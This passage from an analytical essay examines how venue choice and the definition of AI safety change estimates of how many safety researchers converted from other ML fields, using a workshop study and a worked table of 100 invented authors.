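Leaving out forum posts can also misclassify people as converts. Someone might write about alignment on a forum in 2019, publish four image recognition papers during a doctorate, and then publish a first safety paper in 2024. A count based only on conference papers would classify this person as an image researcher who changed field, although they were interested in alignment all along.

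Adding workshops and forums to the corpus would help, but it would also introduce new errors. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports that submissions to the workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The 2026 figure exceeds the tracker's total for interpretability at three conferences over eight years, although the tracker counts only accepted papers. One person was first author of six submissions, and the share of submissions with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. These single-author papers tended to contain more AI-generated text than average.

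A sole author gets full credit for a paper under fractional counting, so including every submission could credit much of the field's output to people who let an AI system do most of the writing. Counting only accepted workshop papers would reduce the problem. Arditi and colleagues found that heavily AI-generated papers were much less likely to be accepted, and that in over 90% of spotlight papers, a detector flagged less than a quarter of the text as AI-generated.

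Forum posts are harder to collect systematically, and they range from a few paragraphs to full research papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* found no good systematic way to include them. A reader's question about two websites known for interpretability research revealed that its database also had nothing from Distill, the online journal where Olah and colleagues published their first mechanistic work.

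### One hundred authors under three definitions

The table applies three definitions of AI safety to 100 invented authors whose papers are all correctly classified. The middle definition is the tracker's safety class. The narrow definition leaves out interpretability and adversarial robustness, and the broad one adds research on the robustness and explanation of ordinary ML models. Converts are authors with at least three papers on other ML topics before their first safety paper. Everyone in the table who changed topic had at least three papers on their old topic.

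| Research history | Authors | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, then supervision of advanced models | 15 | convert | convert | convert |
| Attacks on image classifiers, then red-teaming of chatbots | 20 | convert | convert | always in safety |
| Image recognition, then interpretability of language models | 10 | not in safety | convert | convert |
| Interpretability of language models throughout | 15 | not in safety | always in safety | always in safety |
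| Interpretability of language models, then tests for scheming | 10 | convert | always in safety | always in safety |
| Image recognition, then robustness of image classifiers | 10 | not in safety | not in safety | convert |
| Tests for dangerous abilities throughout | 20 | always in safety | always in safety | always in safety |
| **Safety authors** | 100 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| **Converts** | | 45 (69%) | 45 (50%) | 35 (35%) |

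The converts' share falls from 69% to 35% as the definition gets broader. The narrow and middle definitions both give 45 converts, but only 35 authors are converts under both, and only 15 are converts under all three definitions.

Leaving out some venues would also change the figures. If ten of the 20 people who always tested for dangerous abilities published only on forums, a count of conference papers would exclude them, and the converts' share under the middle definition would rise from 50% to 56%.

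A broader definition doesn't always give a lower share. It does here mainly because the 20 people who used to attack image classifiers count as having always worked on safety. But it also adds converts who moved from image recognition to robustness, and in reality there may be many more of them. With 60 such people instead of 10, the broad definition would give 85 converts among 150 authors, or 57%, which is higher than the share under the middle definition.
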